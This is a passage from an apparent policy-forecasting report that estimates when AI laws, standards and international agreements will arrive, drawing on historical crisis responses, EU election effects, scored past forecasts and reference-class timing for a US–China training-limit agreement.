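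EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to reach the Official Journal. As a rough guide, another draft moving at that speed would have to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 to have legal effect when the duties begin. The risk management standard was still a working draft in October 2025. Shorter votes could speed up the later standards, but most of them lack the close models that EN 18286 had in ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management.

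The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again. On this evidence, at least one of the nine areas is likely to have no listed standard when the duties begin. A company can still comply with the Act without a listed standard, but Smith notes that proving compliance is more complex and costly.

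## What speeds the process up or stalls it

The durations in the earlier sections average over years with different conditions. A proposal can sit untouched for a decade and then pass within weeks of a disaster. The hazard rate can change with a proposal's age, as a legislative term runs out, or when outside events affect every pending proposal on a subject at once.

Cox regression can represent a temporary event with a feature that equals 1 while the event lasts and 0 the rest of the time. If the event multiplies a constant hazard λ by m for a period w, it adds (m − 1)λw to the cumulative hazard. Multiplying the hazard by ten for one year therefore adds as much as doubling it for nine years.

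### Two fast responses

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to call a meeting of experts. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on two draft conventions by consensus. Governments adopted both on 26 September, 153 days after the accident. One requires a state to warn others of an accident that could send radiation across a border, and the other provides a framework for sending help.

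The notification convention entered into force 31 days after adoption, and the assistance convention after 153 days. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states, followed by a 30-day wait, and a state could consent by signing, without separate ratification.

The experts also had earlier IAEA texts to work from. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* describes model assistance agreements that the agency circulated in 1967, and guidelines it published on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. After the crisis, states took five months to turn existing guidelines into binding duties. That is a smaller job than drafting a treaty from scratch.

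The quick agreements of 1986 left out the most difficult subject, how safe a reactor has to be, just as the Limited Test Ban had left out its hardest subject in 1963. *International convention on nuclear safety* (Jankowitsch and Flakus) traces the Convention on Nuclear Safety to a conference in September 1991, more than five years after the Chernobyl accident. Experts met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994, and governments adopted the convention on 17 June 1994. It needed 22 ratifications, 17 of them from states with a working reactor, and entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the accident.

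The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the US government's surveillance powers, became law on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The process looks shorter when counted from any formal text. The Attorney General and Patrick Leahy, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, exchanged outlines on 19 September, 37 days before the signature. Senators introduced their bill on 4 October, 22 days before the signature. ProPublica's *H.R.3162* dates the introduction of the final bill to 23 October, three days before the President signed it.

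Congress saved time on the USA PATRIOT Act by skipping steps. Senator Leahy explained in the debate (Congressional Record, *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001*, 2001) that Senate leaders had kept the bill out of committee and that the House had passed a new bill instead of calling a conference. The Attorney General had still not answered senators' written questions when the Senate took its final vote.

Much of the content predated the crisis. In May 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed an amendment with wider emergency wiretaps and a very similar definition of domestic terrorism. The Senate set it aside, voting largely along party lines. Senator John Ashcroft voted against the amendment, then asked Congress for broader powers as Attorney General in 2001.

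### A slow response to a larger crisis

COVID-19 affected every country, but governments still took 1,266 days to adopt a treaty on future pandemics after deciding to negotiate one. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to start talks on 1 December 2021, 22 months after WHO declared an international emergency. They missed their original deadline of May 2024. The World Health Assembly, where all WHO members vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The United States did not take part in the final negotiations, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

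Even then the text was incomplete, because governments had put off the most disputed subject, a system under which countries would share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data and get access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. The Assembly instructed a working group to submit an annex on this to the May 2026 Assembly (resolution reproduced by The World and Japan Database, 2025). On 1 May 2026 the negotiators agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). By November they were aiming for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

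The agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. No state had therefore ratified it by December 2026, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. If the Assembly adopts the annex by the new date, the agreement will open for signature about five and a half years after governments agreed to negotiate it.

The difference from 1986 probably has a lot to do with what governments were asked to give up. Warning a neighbour about an accident causes a government some embarrassment, but sharing pathogens and vaccines involves valuable property, and poorer and richer countries want different terms.

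### Why famous cases exaggerate the effect

People remember the 1986 conventions and the PATRIOT Act as examples of crisis lawmaking because they were fast, so a list of such examples can't show how often a crisis leads to a law. The table adds six other crises and gives the time from each event (for COVID-19, from WHO's declaration) to the signing of a law or the adoption of a treaty text.

| Crisis | Response | Days |
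| --- | --- | --- |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions | 153 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act | 512 |
| Oklahoma City bombing, April 1995 | US antiterrorism act of 1996 | 371 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 |
| Lehman Brothers collapse, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 674 |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | No new treaty; a non-binding declaration in February 2015 | None |
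| Equifax data breach, announced September 2017 | Free credit freezes in 2018, but no general US privacy law | None |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, text only | 1,937 |

Two of the eight crises produced the response within a year, and five did so within two years. Fukushima is the closest comparison with Chernobyl, since both were reactor disasters that governments dealt with through the IAEA. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to strengthen its rules on reactor design, but the parties couldn't agree on the amendment.

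These eight are still not a fair sample, because they are all famous. To build one, a researcher would choose crises by size before looking at what governments did, for example every industrial accident above a certain number of deaths or every data breach above a certain number of victims. Each case would need the same follow-up period, and the researcher would have to decide in advance which measure to look for, because some legislature nearly always passes something after a large disaster. The sample would also need ordinary years, since a law that passes after a crisis might have passed anyway.

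A "focusing event", as the political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term, is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at the same time. *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that they drew attention but that lasting change depended on whether an organised group had a policy ready. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for specific measures. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, so attention went mostly to relief. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended more than a decade of deadlock in Congress over oil spill liability, and Congress already had text from those years to return to.

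Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy on most subjects barely moves for years because the same small group of officials and interests controls it. When attention rises, new groups and committees get involved and policy can change quickly. In later work they looked at yearly percentage changes in US federal spending, programme by programme. If budgets responded smoothly to many small influences, these changes would roughly follow a bell curve. Compared with a bell curve, the actual distribution has more changes near zero, fewer moderate ones and many more very large ones. This pattern is stronger for final decisions, such as budgets and statutes, than for early steps such as committee hearings.

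A forecast based on the average yearly rate of change is too high for most years and much too low for a few. The evidence comes mainly from budgets, which legislators have to revisit every year, so it may not fully apply to new laws. It also doesn't show that crises cause the large changes, or when the next large change will come.

### Drafts, deadlines and the number of parties

A ready text seems to help mostly when there is also a crisis. The IAEA published recommendations on protecting nuclear material from theft in 1972, but governments didn't adopt a convention on the subject until 1979, and it entered into force only in February 1987. The post-Chernobyl conventions, which also grew out of IAEA guidance, took months. Drafts are still useful to forecasters because they can be seen before a crisis happens. Without an existing text, even a severe crisis is likely to start a long negotiation,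 as COVID-19 did.

Fixed deadlines work when missing them would cause immediate trouble, as with the Digital Omnibus on AI. Missing the May 2026 deadline for the pandemic annex had no such consequence, and negotiators moved it. That September, one of the agreement's original negotiators warned about the effects of delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). However, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reported that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

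An expiry date in the agreement itself may shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) used a random sample of international agreements and found that those without an expiry date took twice as long to negotiate. Its explanation is that governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Governments may also prefer expiry dates for subjects that are easier to settle, so adding one to a difficult treaty might not halve the time. Some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers were similarly due to expire after about four years, a limit the administration tried and failed to remove during the negotiations.

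Talks usually take longer with more parties, as Moser and Rose found for trade agreements, but the evidence from the EU is mixed. Golub argued that enlargement speeds up EU decisions because more governments can form more winning coalitions, while later studies found that it slows them down. In Häge's simulation, impatience shortens talks, which suggests how a crisis could offset the delay from having many parties. The 62 states at the 1986 meeting had all just seen the harm an unannounced accident could cause, and they finished in under four weeks.

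### Elections

EU governments postponed talks on car emission limits shortly before Germany's 2013 election and adopted the limits soon after Chancellor Merkel was re-elected. Kleine and Minaudier (2019), in *Negotiating under political uncertainty*, tested whether this happens regularly. They fitted a Cox regression to 14,396 EU proposals from 1976 to 2006, with variables marking the 60 days before each national election. They counted an election as close if the two largest parties finished less than five percentage points apart, and they classed Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain as large states.

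Their estimates imply these reductions in a proposal's hazard during the 60 days, compared with a period with no election:

| Age of proposal | Close election, large state | Close election, small state | Other election, large state | Other election, small state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | 59% | 33% | 28% | 25% |
| 100 days | 36% | 7% | 15% | 19% |
| 300 days | 28% | None detected | 11% | 18% |
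| 500 days | 25% | None detected | 10% | 17% |

Kleine and Minaudier attribute the effect to uncertainty. A government in a tight race avoids taking positions in Brussels that might contradict its campaign at home, and EU talks can rarely finish while a large state has no position. They doubt that busy politicians are the cause, because officials do most of the negotiating. The pattern for large states fits this explanation well, but the pattern for small states doesn't, because there the elections that weren't close had the larger effect on older proposals.

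The headline reduction of 59% applies to a proposal on the day the Commission introduces it, when adoption is very unlikely anyway. The median proposal took 118 days, and by then the reduction is closer to 35%. Many of the proposals were also routine. The median directive took 597 days, and a large technology law is more like a directive than like the thousands of short regulations in the data.

The effect on any one law is therefore modest. With a 36% lower hazard over 60 days, a proposal that is 100 days old loses the equivalent of about 22 ordinary days of progress, and one that is 500 days old loses about 15. Kleine and Minaudier estimate that elections have delayed EU laws by a total of more than six thousand years, but that seems much too high. They multiply a delay by 4,731 affected proposals, which comes to about a year and a half for each one. A 60-day slowdown can't delay a proposal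 by more than 60 days on average, so a proposal would have to pass through many such elections to lose that much time.

EU countries held 139 national elections in the 33 years that Kleine and Minaudier studied, about four a year. The average time the EU takes to pass a law therefore already includes the usual amount of election delay, and a forecaster should add more only when an unusually large number of elections is scheduled.

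Elections can also speed up lawmaking, as Kirpsza found for EU laws before European Parliament elections. The two findings are compatible, because a legislature about to face voters has a reason to finish its pending laws, while one government among many can let a decision wait. For treaties, the effect of elections may depend on the cost of ratifying. *How do elections affect international cooperation?*, which studies 41 global environmental agreements, argues that leaders have a reason to put off costly ratifications until after an election, while developing countries, which often face lower costs, may prefer to ratify before one.

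### A forecast with two kinds of year

Crises can be built into a forecast by treating ordinary years and crisis years separately. Suppose a proposal has a 2% chance of success in an ordinary year and a 30% chance in the year after a crisis, and that any given year has a 10% chance of being a crisis year. (All three rates are invented, and each year is independent of the others.) The chance of success in a year whose type is still unknown is

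0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

A 4.8% chance each year becomes 22% over five years (1 − 0.952⁵). Crisis years are rare, but they account for 3.0 of the 4.8 percentage points. The next table varies only the yearly chance of a crisis.

| Yearly chance of a crisis | Chance of success per year | Chance of success within 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 16% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 22% |
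| 20% | 7.6% | 33% |
| 40% | 13.2% | 51% |

Two forecasters who agree about how legislatures behave could therefore put the five-year chance at 16% and 51%, because one expects a crisis every twenty years and the other expects one every two or three. Doubling the ordinary rate from 2% to 4% matters less, raising the five-year chance from 22% to 29%.

The chance of success in a crisis year matters as much as the chance of a crisis, since the formula multiplies them. The biased list distorts estimates of the chance of success. A forecaster who thought only of the PATRIOT Act and the 1986 conventions might put it at 90% instead of 30%, which would raise the five-year probability from 22% to 44%.

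The forecast should also change when a crisis happens. If one begins today, the proposal has a 30% chance of success this year, and its five-year chance rises to 43%. If the year ends without success, the chance over the remaining four years is 18%, because the crisis is no longer pushing governments to act.

The yearly chance of a crisis and the chance that a proposal succeeds after one have to use the same definition of a crisis. Minor incidents are more common than catastrophes but less likely to produce laws, so multiplying the frequency of minor incidents by the success rate after catastrophes would greatly overstate the chance of success. With a 40% yearly chance of an incident and a 30% chance of success after each, the proposal has a 51% chance of succeeding within five years. If only one incident in eight is serious enough to get that response, and the rest leave the proposal with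 its ordinary 2% yearly chance, the yearly chance of a real crisis is 5% and the five-year chance of success is 16%.

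## Past forecasts of AI governance compared with what happened

The crisis rates in the last section were invented, but a real forecaster has to estimate them, and past forecasts show how well people do this. Between 2021 and 2025, people used public websites, workshops and political speeches to predict AI laws and treaties, and many of their deadlines have now passed.

Most of the numerical forecasts come from a few platforms. Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative combine the probabilities that their users submit. On Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Manifold works the same way but uses play money.

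The Brier score measures the error of a yes-or-no forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a completely certain forecast that turns out wrong scores 1.

### Forecasts of the AI Act

Eight months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, PhilippSchoenegger (2021) asked Metaculus users, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* The question resolved on 21 May 2024, when the Council approved the law, and the final estimate was 30 May. The error was only nine days, but forecasters could keep updating until the end, when only the Council's vote was left.

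The shorter questions were also fairly easy. In June 2023, 33 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) gave a 62% chance that the Parliament would settle its negotiating position before 16 June. It did so on 14 June. That October, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* The final forecast was 99%, and the Act does regulate them, under the name general-purpose models.

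Forecasters also had to estimate how long the slow steps after the political deal would take. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) asked whether the law would appear in the Official Journal before 25 May 2024. The final forecast was a 16% chance, and the law appeared on 12 July, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Some steps went faster than observers expected. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) described fears that Germany, France and Italy would block the deal. Those fears ended when national ambassadors approved it in February 2024. The article forecast the Parliament's final vote for early April, but the vote took place on 13 March, as Slaughter and May's *Are you ready for the EU AI Act?* reported that day.

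### Forecasts of US rules and of treaties

In May 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and AI specialists. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that only five or six people answered each question on average. Participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require reporting of large training runs by 2026.

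President Biden's executive order imposed that duty 167 days later, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The forecast was badly wrong if the question was whether the government would impose the duty at any point by 2026, but right if the duty still had to be in force then. Aldred's summary is unclear on this, and the table below uses the first reading.

Forecasts of a federal AI law varied with the number of people making them. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* asked about mandatory safety evaluations or licensing, and counted lasting executive orders as well as statutes. In April 2025 it showed a 34% chance before 2026, 64% before 2028, 69% before 2029 and 66% before 2030. The last two figures are inconsistent, because anything that happens before 2029 also happens before 2030. Only four people had traded. Polymarket's question on an AI safety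 bill in 2025 had 499 traders, according to Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*, and resolved No, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* had stricter criteria, excluding executive orders and funding laws. Its final forecast was a 1% chance of a qualifying law before 2026, and none passed. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) also correctly gave almost no chance that the 2025 budget law would ban state AI laws for five or more years.

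Two versions of the Manifold page *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency* list other forecasts from around 2024 and 2025 as related questions. On the earlier version, traders gave an 8% chance to Congress passing a major AI law by 10 January 2025, 13% to a new federal AI agency by the end of 2024, and 43% to the US regulating AI development by the end of 2025. On the later version, the chance of the US regulating AI development by the end of 2025 had fallen to 15%, and traders gave 18% to an international AI watchdog in London by January 2026.

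Nearly all the treaty forecasts are still pending. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* showed a 35% chance that the US and China would sign such a treaty by 2030, and 70% by 2040. A nearly identical question, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, showed 20% and 37%. The second set should be lower because a state can sign a treaty without becoming a party, but the gap is large enough that some of it probably comes from different people answering the two questions. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a later snapshot, showed that the second question had resolved No for 2025 and that its 2030 figure had dropped to 16%.

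| Event | Source and date | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parliament settles its AI Act position by mid-June 2023 | Metaculus, June 2023 | 62% | Yes | 0.14 |
| AI Act covers foundation models | RyanBeck and colleagues, final | 99% | Yes | 0.00 |
| AI Act published before 25 May 2024 | Good Judgment Open, final | 16% | No | 0.03 |
| US requires reporting of large training runs by 2026 | Aldred, May 2023 | 15% | Yes, until revoked | 0.72 |
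| Major AI law from Congress by 10 January 2025 | Manifold, about 2024 | 8% | No | 0.01 |
| New US agency for AI by end of 2024 | Manifold, about 2024 | 13% | No | 0.02 |
| AI watchdog in London by January 2026 | Manifold, about 2025 | 18% | No | 0.03 |
| Binding US safety rules in force before 2026 | Manifold, April 2025 | 34% | No | 0.12 |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, final | 1% | No | 0.00 |
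| Five-year ban on state AI laws in the budget law | Metaculus, mid-2025 | 0.1% | No | 0.00 |
| US and China party to an AI treaty by 2025 | Metaculus, undated | 1% | No | 0.00 |

The eleven probabilities add up to 2.7, and three of the events happened, so the forecasts were not too high or too low overall. The average Brier score is 0.10, and two thirds of the total error comes from the reporting question. If that question counts as a No, the average drops to 0.03.

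These numbers overstate the forecasters' skill, because several are final forecasts made when the answer was nearly known. Answering 0% to all eight questions outside the EU would have scored 0.13, barely worse than the actual forecasts' 0.11.

### Official promises

On 13 April 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a framework for AI legislation that he planned to refine "in the coming weeks", as Fox News reported. That month the law firm Arnold & Porter predicted in *AI Is Here to Stay* (2023) that broad regulation from Congress would take "months (likely years)".

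Schumer launched the effort in a speech on 21 June and said that "months would be the proper timeline," according to Washington Examiner's *Senate stalls on artificial intelligence legislation while Schumer organizes 'forums'*. In late October he said the Senate was still months away from taking up a bill, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated that January, lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images. More than 41 months after the speech, Congress still hadn't passed a broad AI law.

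The British government has repeatedly delayed its AI bill. In July 2024 the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, said that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models. According to Computer Weekly (2026), there was talk of a draft bill by the end of that year. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported that ministers then postponed the bill by at least a year to write a broader one. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, didn't include it (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). By December the government wanted an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

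The expected wait therefore grew from about five months to at least a year, and then there was no expected date. This pattern fits a falling hazard, in which the chance of arrival in any given month drops as the wait goes on. A forecaster who added the latest official delay to the current date would have predicted too early a date every time.

The European Commission made the same kind of error about a law that had already passed. In early July 2025 it rejected calls to delay the AI Act, and a spokesperson said its commitment to the Act's goals "remains unchanged" (Claims Journal (2025)). The Commission proposed a delay 139 days later. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the change partly to sustained industry pressure.

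### Do the errors run one way?

| Instrument | Forecasts and promises checked | Direction of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive statutes | Schumer's "months", the UK bill, the AI Act's steps, odds of a US law | Officials too early; crowds mixed |
| Binding treaties | US–China treaty by 2025 | None, but the question was easy |
| Standards | Official deadlines for the AI Act's standards | Too early |
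| Executive action | US reporting duty, order against state AI laws | Reporting duty came sooner than expected |
| Voluntary commitments | Joint statement by three labs before 2027 | Unclear |

One prediction in the executive action row has no probability. In October 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* counts the first half as correct, because Trump signed an order against those laws within two months. The second half is still open. A prediction that combines a fast process, such as issuing an executive order, with a slow one, such as Supreme Court review, can therefore take years to score.

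Participants in the 2023 workshop gave a 50% chance that three of the largest labs would jointly make a voluntary commitment to constrain AI development or deployment. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. That could count as the commitment in the forecast, but it could also count as no constraint, because the companies set the thresholds themselves.

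This sample is too small to show a pattern by instrument, since each instrument has only a handful of cases at most and the cases for standards all come from one law. The results are consistent with the durations in earlier sections, where presidents acted quickly and legislatures didn't. The evidence is slightly better that kinds of forecaster differ. The officials responsible for a measure predicted dates that were too early in all three cases above, while outsiders made errors in both directions.

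### Why promises run early

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross studied people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. They asked 37 students to predict when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55.5 days, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. In another experiment, people who predicted how long someone else would take were not overoptimistic.

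That matches the difference between Schumer and the law firm. But a student controls most of the work on a thesis, while a senator needs 60 votes, so the same habit could produce larger errors in politics. Politicians also have reasons to name an early date, such as persuading colleagues that a bill is moving. We can't tell from the outcome whether Schumer believed the timeline or was using it to create momentum.

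Some forecasts are wrong because they treat an announcement as a binding commitment. In the King's Speech, the government promised only to "seek" legislation, and the Commission's spokesperson defended the AI Act's goals without promising its dates, so neither statement set a fixed schedule.

Schumer's speech is also an example of drawing lessons only from successes. According to the transcript published by CSIS, the think tank that hosted the speech, he told listeners not to "count Congress out" and cited four recent laws on infrastructure, semiconductors, pandemic relief and clean energy. The semiconductor law had taken 790 days from its first version, so it was a poor precedent for "months". The pandemic and clean energy laws passed through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but covers only budget measures. A law that put safety duties on AI developers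 couldn't have used it. A fairer reference class would have included the privacy bills that Congress had failed to pass.

### Treating inaction as permanent

Answering "no" to every question because earlier promises failed works well when deadlines are short, as with the eight questions outside the EU, but it is a poor guide to questions with longer deadlines. The EU's law on women in company boardrooms passed after ten years in the Council, and the US changed its oil spill liability rules after more than a decade of deadlock.

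In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht makes a strong case that setting meaningful international rules before very powerful AI arrives is "nearly impossible". Leicht argues that the US needs little from other countries on AI, and that checking compliance could expose secrets about the leading models. Governments' views of AI also change faster than they can negotiate, so they keep reopening earlier compromises.

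Events since then mostly support Leicht. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. But on 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of "a dangerous tipping point" and called for an urgent agreement on four safeguards, which he hopes to secure during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Burnham has only called for an agreement, so this doesn't refute Leicht, but it does count against the essay's view that wake-up calls are becoming less likely to change anything.

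Leicht's argument is better than simple extrapolation because it rests on incentives, which can change. The essay opens with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which ended an arms race after years of failure, once Britain could no longer afford to compete. Leicht expects crises to lead to narrow agreements on AI, and advises people to prepare texts for them now. The forecast gives no date or probability, so nobody can score it.

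Forecasters on Metaculus may also be overreacting to a period without new rules. During the second half of 2025, they cut their estimate of the chance of a federal requirement for AI safety checks before 20 January 2029 from 35% to 25%. If the monthly chance of such a rule stayed constant, a few months without one would justify a drop of only two or three percentage points. The rest of the drop could be a justified response to the administration's hostility to regulation, or it could be unjustified discouragement. The question won't resolve for another two years unless a rule arrives first.

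A panel of experts gave more weight to sudden action. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026)). Two days later, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models, but it showed that such an intervention was possible.

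### A forecast that nobody can score

A 2023 report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre examined whether governments would have time to agree limits on dangerous AI training. It gave a 60% chance, with a range of 48% to 72%, that policy elites would have a "risk awareness moment" by 2026. After such a moment, concern is so high that "extreme measures to reduce these risks become possible, though not inevitable," a definition the report takes from an earlier analysis of AI agreements.

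The word "possible" makes this very hard to check. Adopting extreme measures would show that the moment had come, but if governments don't adopt them, the definition gives no way to tell whether the moment never came or they chose not to act. The report's signs of an approaching moment don't help much either. They include major new models and advisers briefing senior legislators on extinction risk, which could easily happen without making extreme measures any more likely.

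The 60% is also ambiguous. The report gives a 44% chance that the US was already having its moment in 2023, and gives the 60% for an alternative scenario in which it wasn't. If both numbers hold, the total chance that the US has its moment by 2026 is 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.6, or 78%.

A forecaster could instead have asked whether a US or Chinese leader would publicly support mandatory limits on training runs by the end of 2026. Judging by Trump's speech to the UN, the answer for the US is probably No. Burnham's warning would come closer, but the forecast was about the US and China. A No on this replacement question doesn't prove the original forecast wrong.

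The report's estimates of timing are easier to compare with past cases. It adopts an estimate of about four years from the moment to a negotiated agreement, and cites a 70% chance that the agreement would then enter into force within six months. Of the nine arms control treaties in the earlier table that entered into force, only the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the INF Treaty did so that quickly. But those had only three and two original parties, and New START, also with two, took ten months. For an agreement between a few powers, 70% is therefore optimistic but not absurd, if it is taken to exclude treaties like SALT II that never entered into force.

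The report's discussion of the bodies that check compliance is less careful. It cites the commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, set up in the year the treaty was signed, as an example of how quickly such bodies can start. But this is only a preparatory commission, and the treaty still isn't in force.

### Testing simulators on past proposals

Researchers have also started to test whether AI models can predict which proposals will succeed. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,233 laws, proposals and other policy documents and tested whether language models could predict if each proposal would be adopted, whom it would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. For adoption, they tested their main model, whose training data ended in September 2021, on measures from 2024 onward, so it could not have memorized the outcomes.

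The adoption forecasts were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on adopted proposals and its accuracy on failed ones. A model that always predicts failure scores 0.50.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Jurisdiction only, with no language model | 0.86 |
| Text of the proposal | 0.80 |
| Text plus dated events before the proposal | 0.89 |
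| Simulated negotiation between AI agents | 0.96, contaminated |

Predictions based only on where a proposal was made were more accurate than those based on its text, unsurprisingly, because the share of proposals completed differs so much between Congress and the EU. When the model was also given earlier events, it did slightly better than the location-only predictions. Le and colleagues treat the 0.96 as an upper limit because information about the outcomes had leaked into that test.

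Even 0.89 would be less useful for forecasting bills in Congress than it sounds. Le and colleagues found 558 AI-related bills across six Congresses, of which 14, or 2.5%, became law. A model that was right about 89% of the bills that became law and 89% of those that failed would pick about 12 of the 14 laws, but it would also wrongly pick about 60 bills that failed. Only one in six of the bills it picked would become law. The test also covers only whether a proposal succeeds, not when.

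The benchmark has the same problem with censored cases as the duration studies. Researchers can record an adoption on the day it happens, but a bill may not count as failed until its legislature adjourns. Among recent cases that couldn't have been in the model's training data, only three had clearly failed, too few for a clean test. Le and colleagues have therefore stored 68 dated predictions about pending measures, which they will score after the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

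## Estimating when AI laws and agreements will arrive

Le and colleagues stored 68 predictions, each about a named measure and a date, so anyone can score them later. A forecaster can write the same kind of prediction by hand, using the durations and formulas from the earlier sections. The two worked examples below cover a US–China agreement to limit AI training and a binding US federal law on the most advanced AI.

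### A procedure

1. Define the milestone. Name the body that has to act, the weakest text that would count, and the event that stops the clock, such as signature or application. The 2023 workshop forecast on reporting large training runs is hard to score because it's unclear whether a duty that a later president revoked should count.
2. Choose several reference classes before working out their averages, and give each one a weight. Check that their clocks start and stop at the same events.
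3. Estimate the completion share separately from the timing. If nobody has counted the failures, the forecaster has to guess the share and should say so.
4. Multiply the two, counting only the time that remains. If the case has already reached some stage, compare it with cases that reached the same stage.
5. Adjust for the particular case. Give the direction and rough size of each adjustment, so that a reader can reject one and keep the others.
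6. List the events that would change the estimate, and by how much, before any of them happens.

The adjustments come late because someone who starts with a view of the particular case will tend to pick reference classes that support it.

### A US–China agreement to limit AI training

The Bristol AI Safety Centre's report took its four-year figure from an earlier analysis, also from 2023, of how the United States and China might agree to limit AI training. Under that agreement, neither country would allow training runs that were likely to produce powerful AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend. Officials would judge the risk of a run from signs such as its size. Each side could check the other through on-site inspections and mechanisms built into chips. Members might also have to stop exporting AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

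The milestone is reached when both governments sign an agreement, which doesn't have to be a formal treaty. The analyst thought it at least 40% likely that the agreement would start as something less formal, so a question about a "treaty" should get a lower probability.

#### Timing

The analyst used five reference classes.

| Reference class | What the clock measures | Mean (years) | Weight | Contribution (years) |
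| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements on long-range nuclear weapons | Formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on a category of nuclear weapons | Formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the safeguards agreement's entry into force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
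| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | | 4.5 |

The last two classes come from Simonelli's data. The safeguards agreements let the IAEA inspect countries without nuclear weapons. They have a fifth of the weight but account for 41% of the average, which falls to 3.3 years without them.

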